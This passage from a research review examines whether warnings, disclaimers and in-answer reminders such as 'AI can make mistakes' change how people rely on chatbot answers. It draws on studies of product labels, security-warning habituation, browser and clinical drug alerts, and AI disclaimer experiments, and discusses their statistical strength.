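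When Frantz moved safety information from the warning section into the directions for use, the share of participants who read it rose from 48% to 82%. Compliance more than doubled when the wording was explicit, for example when the label told people to open a window and didn't just mention good ventilation. Combining the two changes made compliance six times as high as with the original label. Using a numbered list made no significant difference, even though people in other studies say they prefer lists.

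The sixfold increase in compliance followed changes to both the label's placement and its wording. Pobojewski does not give the compliance rate for the original label, so only a minority may have complied even after the increase. The rise in reading is easier to interpret because only the placement changed.

The master's thesis *The influence of position, highlighting, and imbedding on warning effectiveness* describes an experiment in which people used a real product and then said whether they had noticed, read and followed the warning. Moving the warning section to the top, middle or bottom of the label had no reliable effect on compliance, and neither did highlighting it. Compliance fell when the section opened with a superfluous statement before the critical one, because people stopped reading too soon. In the best condition, 37% complied.

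The thesis also included a label that put the critical information in the directions and had no warning section. Many more people who saw that version read the information and remembered it fully when asked, yet forgot to act on it while using the product. A separate section may therefore make a warning more memorable for those who read it, while putting it in the directions gets more people to read it. These two experiments suggest why Wogalter and colleagues call the evidence on placement within instructions equivocal.

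Distance and effort matter at least as much as wording. *IE 2001 Product Recall* (2017), a text on how to write recall notices, describes a 1989 experiment in which a sign warned that a door was broken and could injure people. Almost nobody used a different door unless there was one a few feet away. Signs about eye injuries in racquetball increased the use of goggles only when goggles were available right beside the court. Purmehdi found only four suitable articles on the burden of complying, too few for a separate estimate, so he included them in a group of miscellaneous factors, which had an average effect of 0.28.

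To heed "check important info", the man with the sore back has to think of a reliable source, find the right page and compare it with what the chatbot told him. That effort is more like walking round the building than using the next door. Checking would take much less effort if there were a link to the drug's official leaflet beside the sentence about ibuprofen.

### What repetition does to attention

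Most experiments on product warnings show people a warning once, but a regular chatbot user sees the same footer thousands of times. Research on security warnings is a closer match because office workers also see them repeatedly. The main problem with security warnings is habituation, which means that people pay less attention to a signal as it is repeated.

People habituate to warnings almost immediately. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues used fMRI, which tracks brain activity, and saw activity in the visual areas drop sharply the second time people looked at a warning, then fall further after that. In a related study, Anderson, Vance and colleagues also found a decline for pictures of ordinary software, though it was steeper for security warnings. They concluded that users stop seeing warnings because of how the brain handles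 anything familiar, not because they are lazy.

These were single sessions, and attention might recover after a night's rest. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) tested this by scanning each of 15 people at the same time of day on five consecutive days, while tracking their eye movements. Each day the participants saw 260 images for three seconds each, including 40 warnings that each appeared four times. Twenty of the warnings always looked the same, while the other twenty looked different each time, with an added symbol, a red background, a jiggle, or a zoom towards the viewer.

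People's eyes settled on an average of 9.1 points in an image on the first day and 7.4 by the fifth. Attention recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the overall decline. In the brain scans, the recovery was no longer significant by the last day.

Changing a warning's appearance slowed this decline but did not stop it. Within a day, each repetition reduced gaze by about 0.31 points for an unchanging warning and about 0.20 for a changing one, a decline roughly a third slower. Across the week, the decline was about a fifth slower. Changing the warnings did not improve recovery from one day to the next.

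People don't ordinarily view 260 images a day in a scanner, so Vance and colleagues also ran a three-week field experiment. Participants installed apps on mobile devices and saw about five permission warnings a day. Their adherence to the warnings fell substantially over the three weeks, but it fell more slowly and stayed higher when the warnings changed their appearance. The researchers' university describes the gain as people heeding warnings 20 percent more of the time (BYU Marriott School of Business, *Paying Attention to Notifications*, 2018).

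People also stop reading a familiar box, even when its content changes. In a 2013 experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, described by Vance and colleagues, participants saw the same dialog message repeatedly in quick succession. When the message changed, only 14% noticed immediately. In a 2009 study by Sunshine and colleagues, people remembered how they had dealt with earlier security warnings and did the same again, even when the new risk was different.

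This is a problem for developers who want to put specific caveats in the same place as the general notice. If the grey line has read "AI can make mistakes" for a year and then changes to "This answer is probably out of date", most readers may well miss the change. They might also miss caveats elsewhere on the screen. Kirwan, Anderson and colleagues, in *Using fMRI to Measure Stimulus Generalization of Software Notification to Security Warnings*, investigated whether people who tune out frequent, harmless notifications also tune out rare security warnings. Biologists have long known that animals and people carry habituation over from one stimulus to a similar one, which is a reason to make a specific caveat look different from the everyday notice.

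### Browser warnings in daily use

Warnings appear more effective in records of real use than in some laboratory studies. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million warnings shown to Chrome and Firefox users. Each warning filled the page and blocked the site until the user clicked past it. Firefox users clicked past about a tenth of the malware and phishing warnings, and Chrome users clicked past up to about a quarter.

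Certificate warnings, which appear when a browser can't confirm a site's identity, did worse. Users clicked through about a third of them in Firefox and 70% in Chrome. Many certificate errors come from harmless sites with faulty settings, so users have often clicked through before without harm. Users were also least likely to heed warnings about the most common type of certificate error, which Akhawe and Felt took as a sign of warning fatigue. Design probably contributed too, because Firefox remembered by default which sites a user had approved, while Chrome showed the warning again on the next visit, giving users more chances to click through the same one.

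Felt and colleagues then redesigned Chrome's certificate warning, in *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015). They wanted users to understand the threat and reported that they had failed, but nearly 30% more of all users chose the safe option. The new page had a bright button leading back to safety and hid the way forward behind a link marked "Advanced", so people followed the easiest path without understanding the threat.

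That success would be hard to copy in a chatbot. A browser can make turning back the easy choice because leaving a dangerous page is nearly always right. Hiding every uncertain answer behind an "Advanced" link would protect people from wrong answers but also keep them from many correct ones.

### Drug alerts and false alarms

When a doctor prescribes a drug electronically, the software checks it against the patient's record and may show an alert about an allergy, an interaction or a high dose. The doctor can change the order or override the alert. Van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2006 and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts.

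Overriding an alert can be the right decision. In 2014, Nanji and colleagues examined 157,483 alerts in outpatient care and found that clinicians had overridden 53% of them. The researchers then judged a sample of the overrides against clinical criteria and found that about half were appropriate. The share varied by type of alert, from 92% for allergy alerts to 12% for alerts about drugs that need care in patients with weak kidneys. Clinicians overrode both types more than three-quarters of the time, so the override rate alone would not have shown that most of the kidney alerts deserved attention while most of the allergy alerts did not.

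Ancker and colleagues studied in 2017 why clinicians stop responding to alerts. Clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder in a single patient visit. They were also less likely to accept reminders when more of them were repeats for the same patient. But when the hospital system introduced a new alert, responses to it did not decline over time. This suggests that clinicians were reacting to the number of uninformative alerts, and not merely growing tired of alerts in general.

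People adjust quite precisely to the rate of false alarms. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) had students work on a demanding task while alarms went off, and told them that 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were genuine. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were genuine. This strategy, called probability matching, is inefficient when people can't tell genuine alarms from false ones.

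In the earlier example of 100 answers, the chatbot put a specific caveat on 15 wrong answers and 10 right ones, so 60% of the caveats marked real errors. A reader who acted on caveats at that same rate would check about 15 of the 25, chosen more or less at random, and catch about 9 of the 15 marked errors. If checking takes little effort, he should check all 25 and catch all 15. Acting on caveats only as often as they are right can therefore lose two-fifths of their value.

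Many AI coding tools now show alerts asking for permission before they run a command or edit a file. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code approve 93% of these prompts. Like the override rate in hospitals, this high approval rate could mean that most of the proposed actions were fine or that people had stopped looking. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to judge the approved actions, as Nanji and colleagues judged the overrides.

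### Labels on some posts and not others

Social media platforms have tried labeling only some posts, which is much closer to a specific caveat. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans a post with a misleading AI-made image. Some saw no label, while others saw one of several labels that described the image as AI-generated, as altered or manipulated, or as potentially misleading.

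Participants rated how likely they were to share or like the post, did an unrelated task, and then rated how much they believed its claim. On average, labels lowered belief by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. If 100 people who saw the post without a label were ranked from least to most convinced, the first experiment's effect would place a typical person who saw a label at about 42nd rather than 50th. Many people still believed the post.

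The effect depended on the label's wording. In the first experiment, "AI-generated" reduced belief by 0.14 standard deviations and "manipulated" by 0.27. In the second, a label that mentioned AI and warned that the image could mislead people reduced belief by 0.34. The plain "AI-generated" label also had almost no effect on whether people said they would share the post, while the first experiment's other labels made them less likely to say they would. Laws that make chatbots disclose that they are AI require similarly plain information.

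Every image in these experiments was misleading, so any loss of belief counted as an improvement. The experiments can't show whether the labels would also have made people doubt accurate images. Research cited by Wittenberg and colleagues suggests they might have, because labelling news headlines as AI-generated made people trust both true and false headlines less.

Labelling some items can also make people more likely to believe the ones without labels. *The Implied Truth Effect*, a 2020 paper by Pennycook and colleagues, gave this effect its name. In their first experiment, 5,271 people judged the accuracy of news headlines. Some saw warnings on some of the false headlines, while a control group saw no warnings. The warnings made people believe the labelled headlines a little less, but those people also rated the unlabelled false headlines as more accurate than the control group did. The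 researchers saw the same pattern in a second experiment, which asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing.

Readers have some reason to make this inference, because when someone is checking headlines and marking the false ones, an unmarked headline is more likely to be true. Their mistake is to assume that the checker has looked at every headline. When Pennycook and colleagues also marked some true headlines as verified, readers could see that an unmarked headline might be unchecked, and the effect disappeared and even slightly reversed.

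The same thing could happen with a chatbot that hedges too rarely. Suppose it gets 20 of 100 answers wrong, adds caveats to only 4 of those, and never adds one to a right answer. Of the 96 answers without caveats, 16 are wrong, so an answer without a caveat still has a 17% chance of being wrong, only slightly below the 20% for all answers. Before the chatbot added caveats, a reader who checked 25 answers at random would catch about 5 errors. If he now trusts the chatbot to point out its mistakes and checks only the answers with caveats, he catches 4, slightly fewer than before, even though the chatbot has become more honest.

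The effect may not be as strong for chatbots. Readers of headlines saw marked and unmarked items together in one list, so they knew that some had warnings. A chatbot user sees one answer at a time and may never notice that only some answers contain hedges.

### Fixed hazards and changing answers

Purmehdi found no clear effect of frequent exposure to warning labels in either direction. The average effect was 0.12, with a confidence interval that just reached zero, and he notes that the existing studies cover only very low and very high frequencies. One reason may be that habituation does little harm when the hazard stays the same. Someone who has learned to wear gloves when using drain cleaner doesn't need to read the label again.

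Readers can learn the general notice "AI can make mistakes" once, as they can the drain cleaner's label, so not looking at it on the hundredth answer doesn't mean they have forgotten it. But they have to notice a hedge on a specific claim every time. Habituation therefore does the most harm to the most informative caveats, and constant general notices may contribute to it.

Counting how many people comply with a warning is a poor way to study caveats in AI answers, because a reader may be right to ignore a caveat, just as a doctor may be right to override an alert. Some hospital studies judged whether each override was appropriate. Although there are far fewer of these studies, they are a better model for chatbot research than studies that counted how many people put on gloves or goggles after seeing a warning.

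Doctors and browser users also get some imperfect feedback, because after clicking past an alert they often learn whether anything bad followed. Chiantera (2026) points out that in phishing experiments, where an automated system helped people spot fraudulent messages, a description of the system's reliability was not necessarily enough to guide people's behaviour. Experience and feedback more directly influenced how well they adjusted their trust.

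Chatbot users often lack that experience, or get a misleading version of it. The man who ignores the hedge about his kidneys and takes the ibuprofen will probably feel better by the evening. Early kidney damage usually causes no symptoms, so he would feel just as well if the hedge were right, and either way he learns to ignore the next one.

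## Do general "AI can make mistakes" notices change what people do?

A general notice doesn't show users whether a particular answer is wrong, but it could make them more careful with every answer. Researchers have run only a handful of experiments on this. Most found that the notice changed little, though two found signs that a reminder inside the answer can help people resist bad advice.

### The trial with medical students

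The most direct test used ChatGPT's own wording. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 fourth-year medical students three case descriptions, each written to include signs of two possible diagnoses. After choosing a diagnosis, each student read feedback, supposedly from ChatGPT, that argued for the other one. A randomly chosen group saw this feedback with a prominent warning, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The rest saw no warning. All the students could then change their diagnosis.

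Students switched 15.3% of the time without the warning and 15.9% of the time with it. The odds ratio was 1.09 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 2.59), where 1 would mean the warning made no difference.

That interval is too wide to support the word "fail" in the title. For a student who would otherwise have a 15.3% chance of switching, it runs from a chance of about 8% to one of about 32%. The range for the whole group is narrower. If every student answered all three cases, there were 558 decisions, and treating them as independent gives a rough range from 5 percentage points fewer switches to 7 points more. The warning could therefore have reduced switching by about a third without the trial detecting it.

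A realistic effect might be smaller than that. In the meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues, people moved about a seventh less toward the advice when the adviser was described unflatteringly rather than neutrally. The same proportional reduction here would lower switching from 15.3% to about 13.2%. A trial would need more than 4,000 decisions in each group to have a good chance of detecting that difference, and this one had about 280.

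Kıyak and colleagues argue instead that the students already trusted ChatGPT so little that a warning could hardly lower their trust further. They point to an average weight of advice of 0.15, compared with 0.30 in earlier research. But the students had only two diagnoses to choose from, so they couldn't move part of the way towards the advice, and the average weight is just the share who switched. The students may well have distrusted ChatGPT, but they had also just committed to a diagnosis that the case partly supported, and might have kept it even if a senior doctor had disagreed. The trial didn't compare ChatGPT's advice with a senior doctor's.

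The ambiguous cases are a bigger problem. Because neither diagnosis was wrong, switching from one to the other was neither overreliance nor good judgement, so the trial could not show whether the warning made reliance more appropriate.

One result suggests the warning may have had some effect. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those with the warning explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of those without it. The p-value was 0.059, so a gap at least this large would appear about 6% of the time if the warning did nothing. If the gap is real, the warning made some students examine the advice more closely without changing their decision.

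### Would people ask someone else?

Readers can also respond to a notice by seeking a second opinion. *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) asked 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, whether they would. Participants read 15 invented chatbot answers about chest pain, rashes, headaches with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child's fever. The researchers judged ten of the answers accurate. Seven of the 15 had a disclaimer. Eight were written to sound confident and the other seven tentative.

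Between 50% and 89% of participants, depending on the scenario, said they would seek a second opinion after an answer with a disclaimer, compared with 41% to about 88% after an answer without one. Denecke and Gabarron describe the association as modest and inconsistent.

The study's design makes even that description hard to rely on. Four of the five inaccurate answers had no disclaimer, and participants were generally more suspicious of inaccurate answers. That suspicion would make them want more second opinions on the answers without disclaimers, which could hide a real benefit of disclaimers. Everyone also saw the answers in the same order, and the disclaimers differed in wording. For one fever scenario, the reported percentages leave more than a fifth of participants unaccounted for. The study also measured only what participants said they would do, not what they did.

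Tone made little difference to how participants rated the answers. The accurate answers allow the fairest comparison, because five were confident and five tentative. When participants rated how confident the chatbot sounded on a seven-point scale, the confident answers averaged 5.4 and the tentative ones 5.3. Willingness to follow the advice averaged 5.1 for the confident answers and 5.2 for the tentative ones. Inaccurate answers scored only about 4.0 for sounding confident, whichever way they were written, so participants may have judged confidence partly by whether the advice seemed right.

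But the tentative answers may not have been tentative enough. One of them read "It's probably just eye strain or dehydration", which many people would find reassuring. The researchers did not check beforehand that readers would notice a difference in tone, so the study is weak evidence against hedges in general.

### Doubting AI but believing the article

A warning can make people trust AI less in general without making them doubt the text they are reading. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) measured these two effects separately in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*. In their first experiment, with 603 Americans, most participants read a one-sided article, written with ChatGPT's help, that defended trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and high earners eventually benefit everyone.

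One group saw ChatGPT's usual notice after the article. Another first read a 174-word passage explaining that AI systems can reproduce human biases and give false information. After a short word puzzle, participants rated how much they agreed with statements about trickle-down economics and how much they trusted AI-generated information.

The short notice had no significant effect on trust in AI or on belief in the article's claims. The longer passage lowered trust, but its readers agreed with the claims about as much as people who had read no warning. This null result is more informative than the one from the medical students because the researchers also compared how likely the data were with and without an effect. For both warnings, the data on belief were nearly six times as likely if the warning had no effect as if it had one. For the short notice, the data on trust were only 1.6 times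 as likely if it had no effect, so it may have lowered trust slightly.

The second experiment had 620 participants and used an article that included invented experts and statistics. A longer version of the passage about AI again lowered trust, but the small drop in belief in the article's claims was not significant (p = 0.07). After the article, some participants read a 77-word correction, which said that fact-checkers had found some of the article's arguments misleading and gave the main criticisms of the theory. The correction significantly reduced belief, but it was not significantly better than the passage about AI when the researchers compared the two directly. Only readers who saw both the passage and the correction had beliefs statistically indistinguishable from those of people who had never read the misleading arguments.

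The correction worked like a specific caveat because it addressed this article and gave reasons. Spearing and colleagues suggest that people who read only the passage about AI became more sceptical but didn't know enough economics to find the flaws. The man with the sore back may likewise distrust chatbots without knowing enough about drugs to spot a mistake.

A more demanding warning can lower trust considerably. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 500 people to see either a generic disclaimer or one of four sets of cards about the risks of language models. Some sets were about health, and some explained how the models' workings lead to errors. Participants had to wait five seconds on each card, then rate its importance and say whether they already knew the information. Everyone then viewed the same example conversations about health.

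The cards reduced trust in AI for health information by 0.45 standard deviations compared with the disclaimer. That would move a typical person from 50th to about 33rd in a ranking of 100 people from least to most trusting. Cards about health lowered trust further than general ones. They also narrowed the gap in trust between people who understood language models well and those who understood them less, who had trusted them more.

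The researchers had also expected the cards to make people more confident about deciding when to rely on AI, but on average the cards did not. Among people who knew more about AI, those who saw the cards were more confident than those who saw only the disclaimer. Among people less inclined towards effortful thinking, the cards were associated with lower confidence. We can't tell whether either change was good or bad, because participants never had to decide whether to accept correct or incorrect answers. The card groups also spent more time thinking about risk, so the cards' content may not fully explain the drop in trust.

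The experiment shows that, at least among these participants, trust could still fall further with a generic disclaimer in place. Few companies, however, would make users click through a set of cards before every chat.

### Reminders inside the answer

The more encouraging results come from two experiments at the University of Toronto, both of which put the reminder in the chatbot's reply.

The first study, *Disclosures & Disclaimers* (Bo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), tested a GPT-4 tutor in a university database course. The 199 students who completed the assignment answered a hard question alone, then revised their answer with the tutor's help. For some students, the researchers instructed the tutor to end every reply with a reminder about its limits, such as "Remember to verify this information for your specific problem". GPT-4 wrote the reminders, so the wording varied.

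The tutor was bad at this question. Students' marks fell by an average of 0.10 out of 1 after they used it, but they became more confident in their answers. Students who saw the reminders lost 0.05, compared with 0.14 for those who did not (p = 0.06). They also made slightly fewer changes to their answers, 1.04 compared with 1.26, but chance could easily explain that difference (p = 0.19).

Bo, Kumar and colleagues conclude that the reminders made students rely less on the bad advice. That is plausible, but neither result is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. There was a clearer difference in the length of students' messages, which averaged 26 words with the reminders and 22 without (p = 0.03), perhaps because students read in the reminders that the tutor might lack context and supplied more.

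A strength of the experiment is that it used a real assignment that counted towards students' grades. Its weakness is that the tutor mostly made answers worse, so anything that made students ignore it would have looked beneficial. If the tutor had given good advice, ignoring it might have made their answers worse.

The second experiment included both good and bad advice. For *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) recruited 400 people online for two tasks. One was answering logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and the other was estimating how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. Participants answered each question on their own, saw advice from GPT-4o, and then answered again. They earned a small bonus for correct answers. On the LSAT questions, the researchers made the advice right half the time.

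The control group saw plain advice. A second group saw the same advice followed by a fixed reminder to verify it and adapt it to their own problem, since the chatbot might not know their full context. A third group saw advice with uncertain words highlighted, and a fourth saw reasoning that supported an answer without stating the answer.

To measure appropriate reliance, the researchers used only cases in which the participant's first answer differed from the advice, and calculated:

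appropriate reliance ratio = share of helpful advice followed / share of harmful advice followed

A ratio of 1 means people follow good and bad advice equally often. A higher ratio means they can tell the two apart to some extent.

On the LSAT questions, the reminder was the only intervention that significantly raised this ratio (p = 0.04). Participants who saw it followed bad advice less and good advice more. When they followed the advice, their confidence also matched the quality of their decisions more closely. On the jars, people who saw the reminder moved less towards the advice (p = 0.03), but they were not significantly better at telling good advice from bad.

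The LSAT result is encouraging but uncertain. The researchers compared three interventions with the control group on three measures of reliance, once for the LSAT and at three thresholds for the jars. That makes 36 comparisons, and about two would have p-values below 0.05 by chance if no intervention had an effect. At least seven did, so some of the interventions probably had real effects, but the reminder's result was the weakest of the seven. Final accuracy on the LSAT questions did not differ significantly between the control group and any other group.

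A warning can also mark particular places in an answer by highlighting uncertain words. A language model builds text from small pieces called tokens and gives each one a probability. The researchers coloured a token pink if its probability was below about 61% and a stronger red if it was below about 37%. On the LSAT questions, highlighting helped people resist bad advice (p = 0.01) but also seemed to put them off some good advice, and the overall ratio did not improve significantly. On the jars, fewer people fully adopted good estimates (p = 0.02). People also rated the highlighted advice less favourably.

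Colouring uncertain words doesn't reliably show which claims are uncertain. If a chatbot gives "ibuprofen is fine" and "ibuprofen is okay" similar probabilities, the last word may turn red even though both sentences mean the same thing. The chatbot may also give every word of a false sentence a high probability. Participants knew that the colours meant uncertainty, but not how the researchers had calculated it.

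Hiding the answer made people rely more on themselves when the advice was bad, but they took longer. In the jar task, it also made them more likely to ignore good advice. Interventions generally reduced overreliance largely by making people rely less on advice, good or bad, and this was the strongest example.

### When less reliance is a bad bargain

Suppose a reader initially disagrees with 100 pieces of advice, 80 of them right and 20 wrong. Without a notice, he follows 60% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong, a ratio of 1.5. A notice makes him more cautious, and he follows 40% of the right advice and 20% of the wrong.

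| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the notice | 48 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 1.5 |
| With the notice | 32 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 2.0 |

His overreliance has halved and his ratio has improved, but he has rejected 16 more right answers to avoid following 4 wrong ones. This is worthwhile only if following a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a right one. More generally, if a notice lowers the rates of following right and wrong answers by the same number of percentage points, the break-even figure is the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. For a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, that figure is 19.

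The share of wrong advice in an experiment therefore affects how useful a notice appears. In the LSAT task, half the advice was wrong, so the break-even figure was only 1. Spearing and colleagues used only misleading articles, and the database tutor mostly misled students. Current models are right much more often on many everyday questions, so a notice that made people generally more suspicious would lead them to reject more good answers than these experiments suggest.

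Sometimes it is worth rejecting some good advice to avoid following bad advice. If the man wrongly rejects good advice about ibuprofen, his back may be sore for another day, while following bad advice could damage his kidneys. He can also avoid most of this trade-off by calling a pharmacist to check the answer instead of rejecting it. The call takes a few minutes, and he can still take the tablet if the chatbot was right.

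### Why the results differ

Blanchard and colleagues conclude in their review that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the interventions they considered. That is a fair reading, but it rests on only three of the 18 studies in their table: the trial with medical students, the experiments on trickle-down economics, and the study with LSAT questions and jars. One of the three found a benefit on one of its tasks.

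The review classifies all 18 studies as examining reliance, six as examining verification, and only two as examining doubt. It classifies none of the three studies of general notices as examining verification or doubt, so those studies could have missed a notice that made people check answers but left their decisions unchanged.

Several differences between the experiments, including where the reminder appeared, could explain their mixed results. Both experiments with signs of a benefit put it inside the reply, where it is harder to miss than a grey footer. But they also used longer wording than ChatGPT's notice, and the reminder told readers why the advice might not fit their case. Neither of these experiments compared the same wording in two places. The warning to the medical students was also prominent, so visibility alone was evidently not enough.

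People's starting level of trust may also explain why the results differ. The medical students rarely took the advice, which left little room for a warning to reduce switching. But in the jar task, people moved at least slightly towards the advice in about 80% of cases, and the reminder reduced how far they moved. The database students fit this explanation less well, because they began with low trust in chatbots, averaging 3.15 on a seven-point scale, and the reminders still seemed to help them.

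Most people also know already that AI can make mistakes. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, only 11% of respondents found AI results very trustworthy, and about three-quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they check AI output at least some of the time. Medical students who saw no warning in the trial had probably seen the same line many times in ChatGPT, so the trial measured the effect of showing it once more. That effect could be close to zero even if the notice taught people something the first time they saw it. People also get used to warnings, so a reminder that helps in a ten-minute experiment may help less after a year of daily use.

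Whether people could check the advice best explains why the results differ. An LSAT question contains everything needed to check an answer, so a reader who takes "verify this" seriously can reread the argument and find the flaw. The reminder improved appropriate reliance on that task. Nobody can count beans hidden in the middle of a jar, and there the reminder only made people more cautious. The database students could check answers against their lecture material. The medical students could not settle their cases by rereading them, and most readers of the economics article didn't know enough to see what was wrong with it until they read the correction.

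This pattern comes from comparing a few very different studies after the fact, and the two positive results are both statistically weak. To test it properly, researchers would have to show the same notice to people who can check an answer and people who can't. The pattern does fit other evidence in the review, where Blanchard and colleagues found more reliable effects from source citations, which make checking easier, and promising ones from descriptions of where a particular AI tends to fail. Cabrera and colleagues found in 2023 that such descriptions helped people detect errors in three kinds of task. For the man with the sore back, the equivalent would be a notice that this chatbot often overlooks kidney disease when it answers questions about painkillers, so he would know what to ask the pharmacist.

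People don't always check AI answers, even when they can. A public database that the review cites had recorded 1,434 legal cases involving AI hallucinations by May 2026. This count doesn't measure how common the problem is, because it leaves out everyone who checked and caught the error. But looking up whether a court decision exists is one of the simplest checks a person can make, and in many of these cases nobody did it before the document reached a judge.

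## Does it matter where a caveat stands and how it looks?

People easily miss a notice at the bottom of the screen, so an obvious remedy is to move it or make it bigger. But very few experiments have shown people the same caveat in different places in an AI answer. Researchers have tested different positions for warnings on product labels for decades. Most studies of how caveats look in AI answers compare ways of marking doubtful passages.

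In the earlier five-step example, about 33 in 100 readers acted on the caveat. If a better position raised the share who notice it from 80% to 98%, that number would rise only to about 40. But if only 10% had noticed the old grey footer, the same move would raise the number from 4 to 40. Position therefore matters much more when few people see a caveat than when most already do. This is a problem for the experiments below, because most of them made sure that participants had a good chance of seeing the caveat.

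### One disclaimer in three positions

The most direct test is *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026). Fifty-two people read short paragraphs of advice about finance, medicine or AI and gave 378 usable sets of ratings. The paragraphs had either no disclaimer or one at the end in ordinary type, at the end in bold, or in a banner at the top. Participants rated how much the disclaimer had influenced their opinion, from 1 (no influence at all) to 5 (very strong influence).

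| Disclaimer | Number of ratings | Average influence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 3.12 |
| End of paragraph, ordinary type | 99 | 3.23 |
| End of paragraph, bold | 86 | 3.40 |
| Banner at the top | 94 | 3.26 |

The disclaimer's position had no statistically significant effect, but the first row of the table shows that the measure is unreliable. With no disclaimer to influence anyone, every rating should have been 1, yet the average was 3.12. Many people apparently gave a middling answer to a question that made no sense, and they may have done much the same when there was a disclaimer to rate.

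Some people also remember labels they never saw. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 150 of 509 people (29.5%) who had talked to a chatbot without an AI label later reported having seen one. Among those who got the label before the chat, 97.8% remembered it, so false memories could have inflated that figure only slightly. They would have a larger effect for a less obvious notice. If half of a chatbot's users said they remembered its footer, and 29.5% of those who had missed it were among them, only about 29% of all users would have noticed it.

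Todkar's experiment was also too small to rule out a useful effect. If we treat the ratings as independent, bold type raised reported influence by 0.28 points compared with no disclaimer, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.6. The upper end is nearly half a standard deviation. Todkar removed a red border from the banner after a pilot because it was distracting, so the experiment never tested the most conspicuous version. Only the paragraphs about AI had a disclaimer saying the text might be inaccurate or incomplete. The disclaimers on the other paragraphs said the text was general information and not financial or medical advice.

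The AI paragraphs scored 3.11 for influence with the banner and 3.12 with no disclaimer. Todkar reads this as a sign of banner blindness, the habit of ignoring anything that looks like a standard banner. A difference of 0.01 points, from 153 ratings split four ways, is too small to support that interpretation.

Some of Todkar's respondents took the disclaimer as a sign of honesty. One wrote that it made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in the information. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar reaction from interviews with eight AI users. One woman imagined the company behind a low-confidence label thinking, "we want to let you at least know we're trying". If many readers react this way, making a caveat more visible could make an answer more reassuring. But Todkar doesn't say how many did, and compares average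 trust between subjects instead of between paragraphs with and without a disclaimer. The comments therefore don't show that disclaimers raise trust overall.

### A bigger label with the same message

Warren and colleagues also ran a much larger experiment, with 5,151 American users of generative AI. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem, or the dose of labetalol, a blood-pressure drug. The wrong labetalol answer gave a maximum of 7,400 mg a day, about three times the correct maximum.

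About 4,100 of these people saw some indication of confidence. Some saw a small label under the answer that said whether confidence was high or low. Others saw the same information in a more prominent chat bubble, as a figure of 85% or 30%, or in a sentence in the answer with icons for its sources. The remaining participants saw only source icons or no indicator.

On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62, still well above the midpoint. The gap between the two scores did not differ significantly between the displays, so there is no sign that the bubble made a low-confidence rating more persuasive than the small label did. People had a slightly worse impression of the chatbot with the bubble. Once the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the type of display no longer made a significant difference to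 trust.

This is the best evidence that a bigger caveat isn't necessarily a stronger one. But participants had to look at the screenshot for at least 30 seconds, long enough to find a small label. The experiment therefore compared how persuasive the displays were once people had probably seen them. It didn't measure how many people would overlook each one in ordinary use, and participants didn't have to make a decision based on the answer.

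Warren and colleagues' study doesn't show whether a hedge works better before an answer or after it. In the gardening and medical answers, they put confident wording, such as "Plant experts agree", at the beginning and doubtful wording near the end, so position and meaning changed together. A hedge at the start may make readers more careful with everything that follows, while one at the end is fresh in their minds when they decide, provided they read that far. To find out which works better, researchers would have to test the same hedge in each place and let people read at their own pace.

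### What eye tracking can and can't show

Eye tracking shows where people look without relying on what they say they noticed. Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026), in *An Eye Tracking Study*, used it on search pages that included AI-written summaries. The top left of the page still drew the most attention, as it did before such summaries existed, and people engaged significantly more with the AI content than with the ordinary links. This suggests that people are more likely to see a caveat at the start of a summary than one at the end, where Google put the disclaimer on its health summaries, behind a "Show more" button. But people can look at part of a page without reading every line, and the findings may not apply to chat windows, which are laid out differently from search pages.

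*Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) tested notices about the use of AI, placed above news articles. Some participants saw one line, such as "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool," while others saw a paragraph that also explained what the AI had done and how people had reviewed the article. These notices aren't quite caveats, since they describe how journalists produced the text but don't warn that it may be wrong.

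In the laboratory, the researchers told participants to read the notice at the top of a short article before starting on the article itself. Six of the 40 (15%) still said afterwards that they had not noticed or read it in at least one session. A grey line under a chat box is not at the top of the text, and people using a chatbot outside a laboratory are not told to read it.

Prajod and colleagues excluded those six people and had usable eye-tracking data for 30 of the others. People who saw the one-line notice spent about 19% more time with their eyes resting on the page than people who saw the full paragraph, and their eyes jumped about 18% more often. The researchers think the short notice left readers wondering what the AI had done, so they scanned the article for signs of it.

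That is possible, but the eye tracker recorded the notice and the article together, so nobody knows how long people looked at the notice itself. Different people read the short and long versions, and with roughly 15 in each group, a few slow readers could explain some of the gap. People may also have looked longer because they were suspicious, confused or interested. The experiment did not test whether anyone believed the article less.

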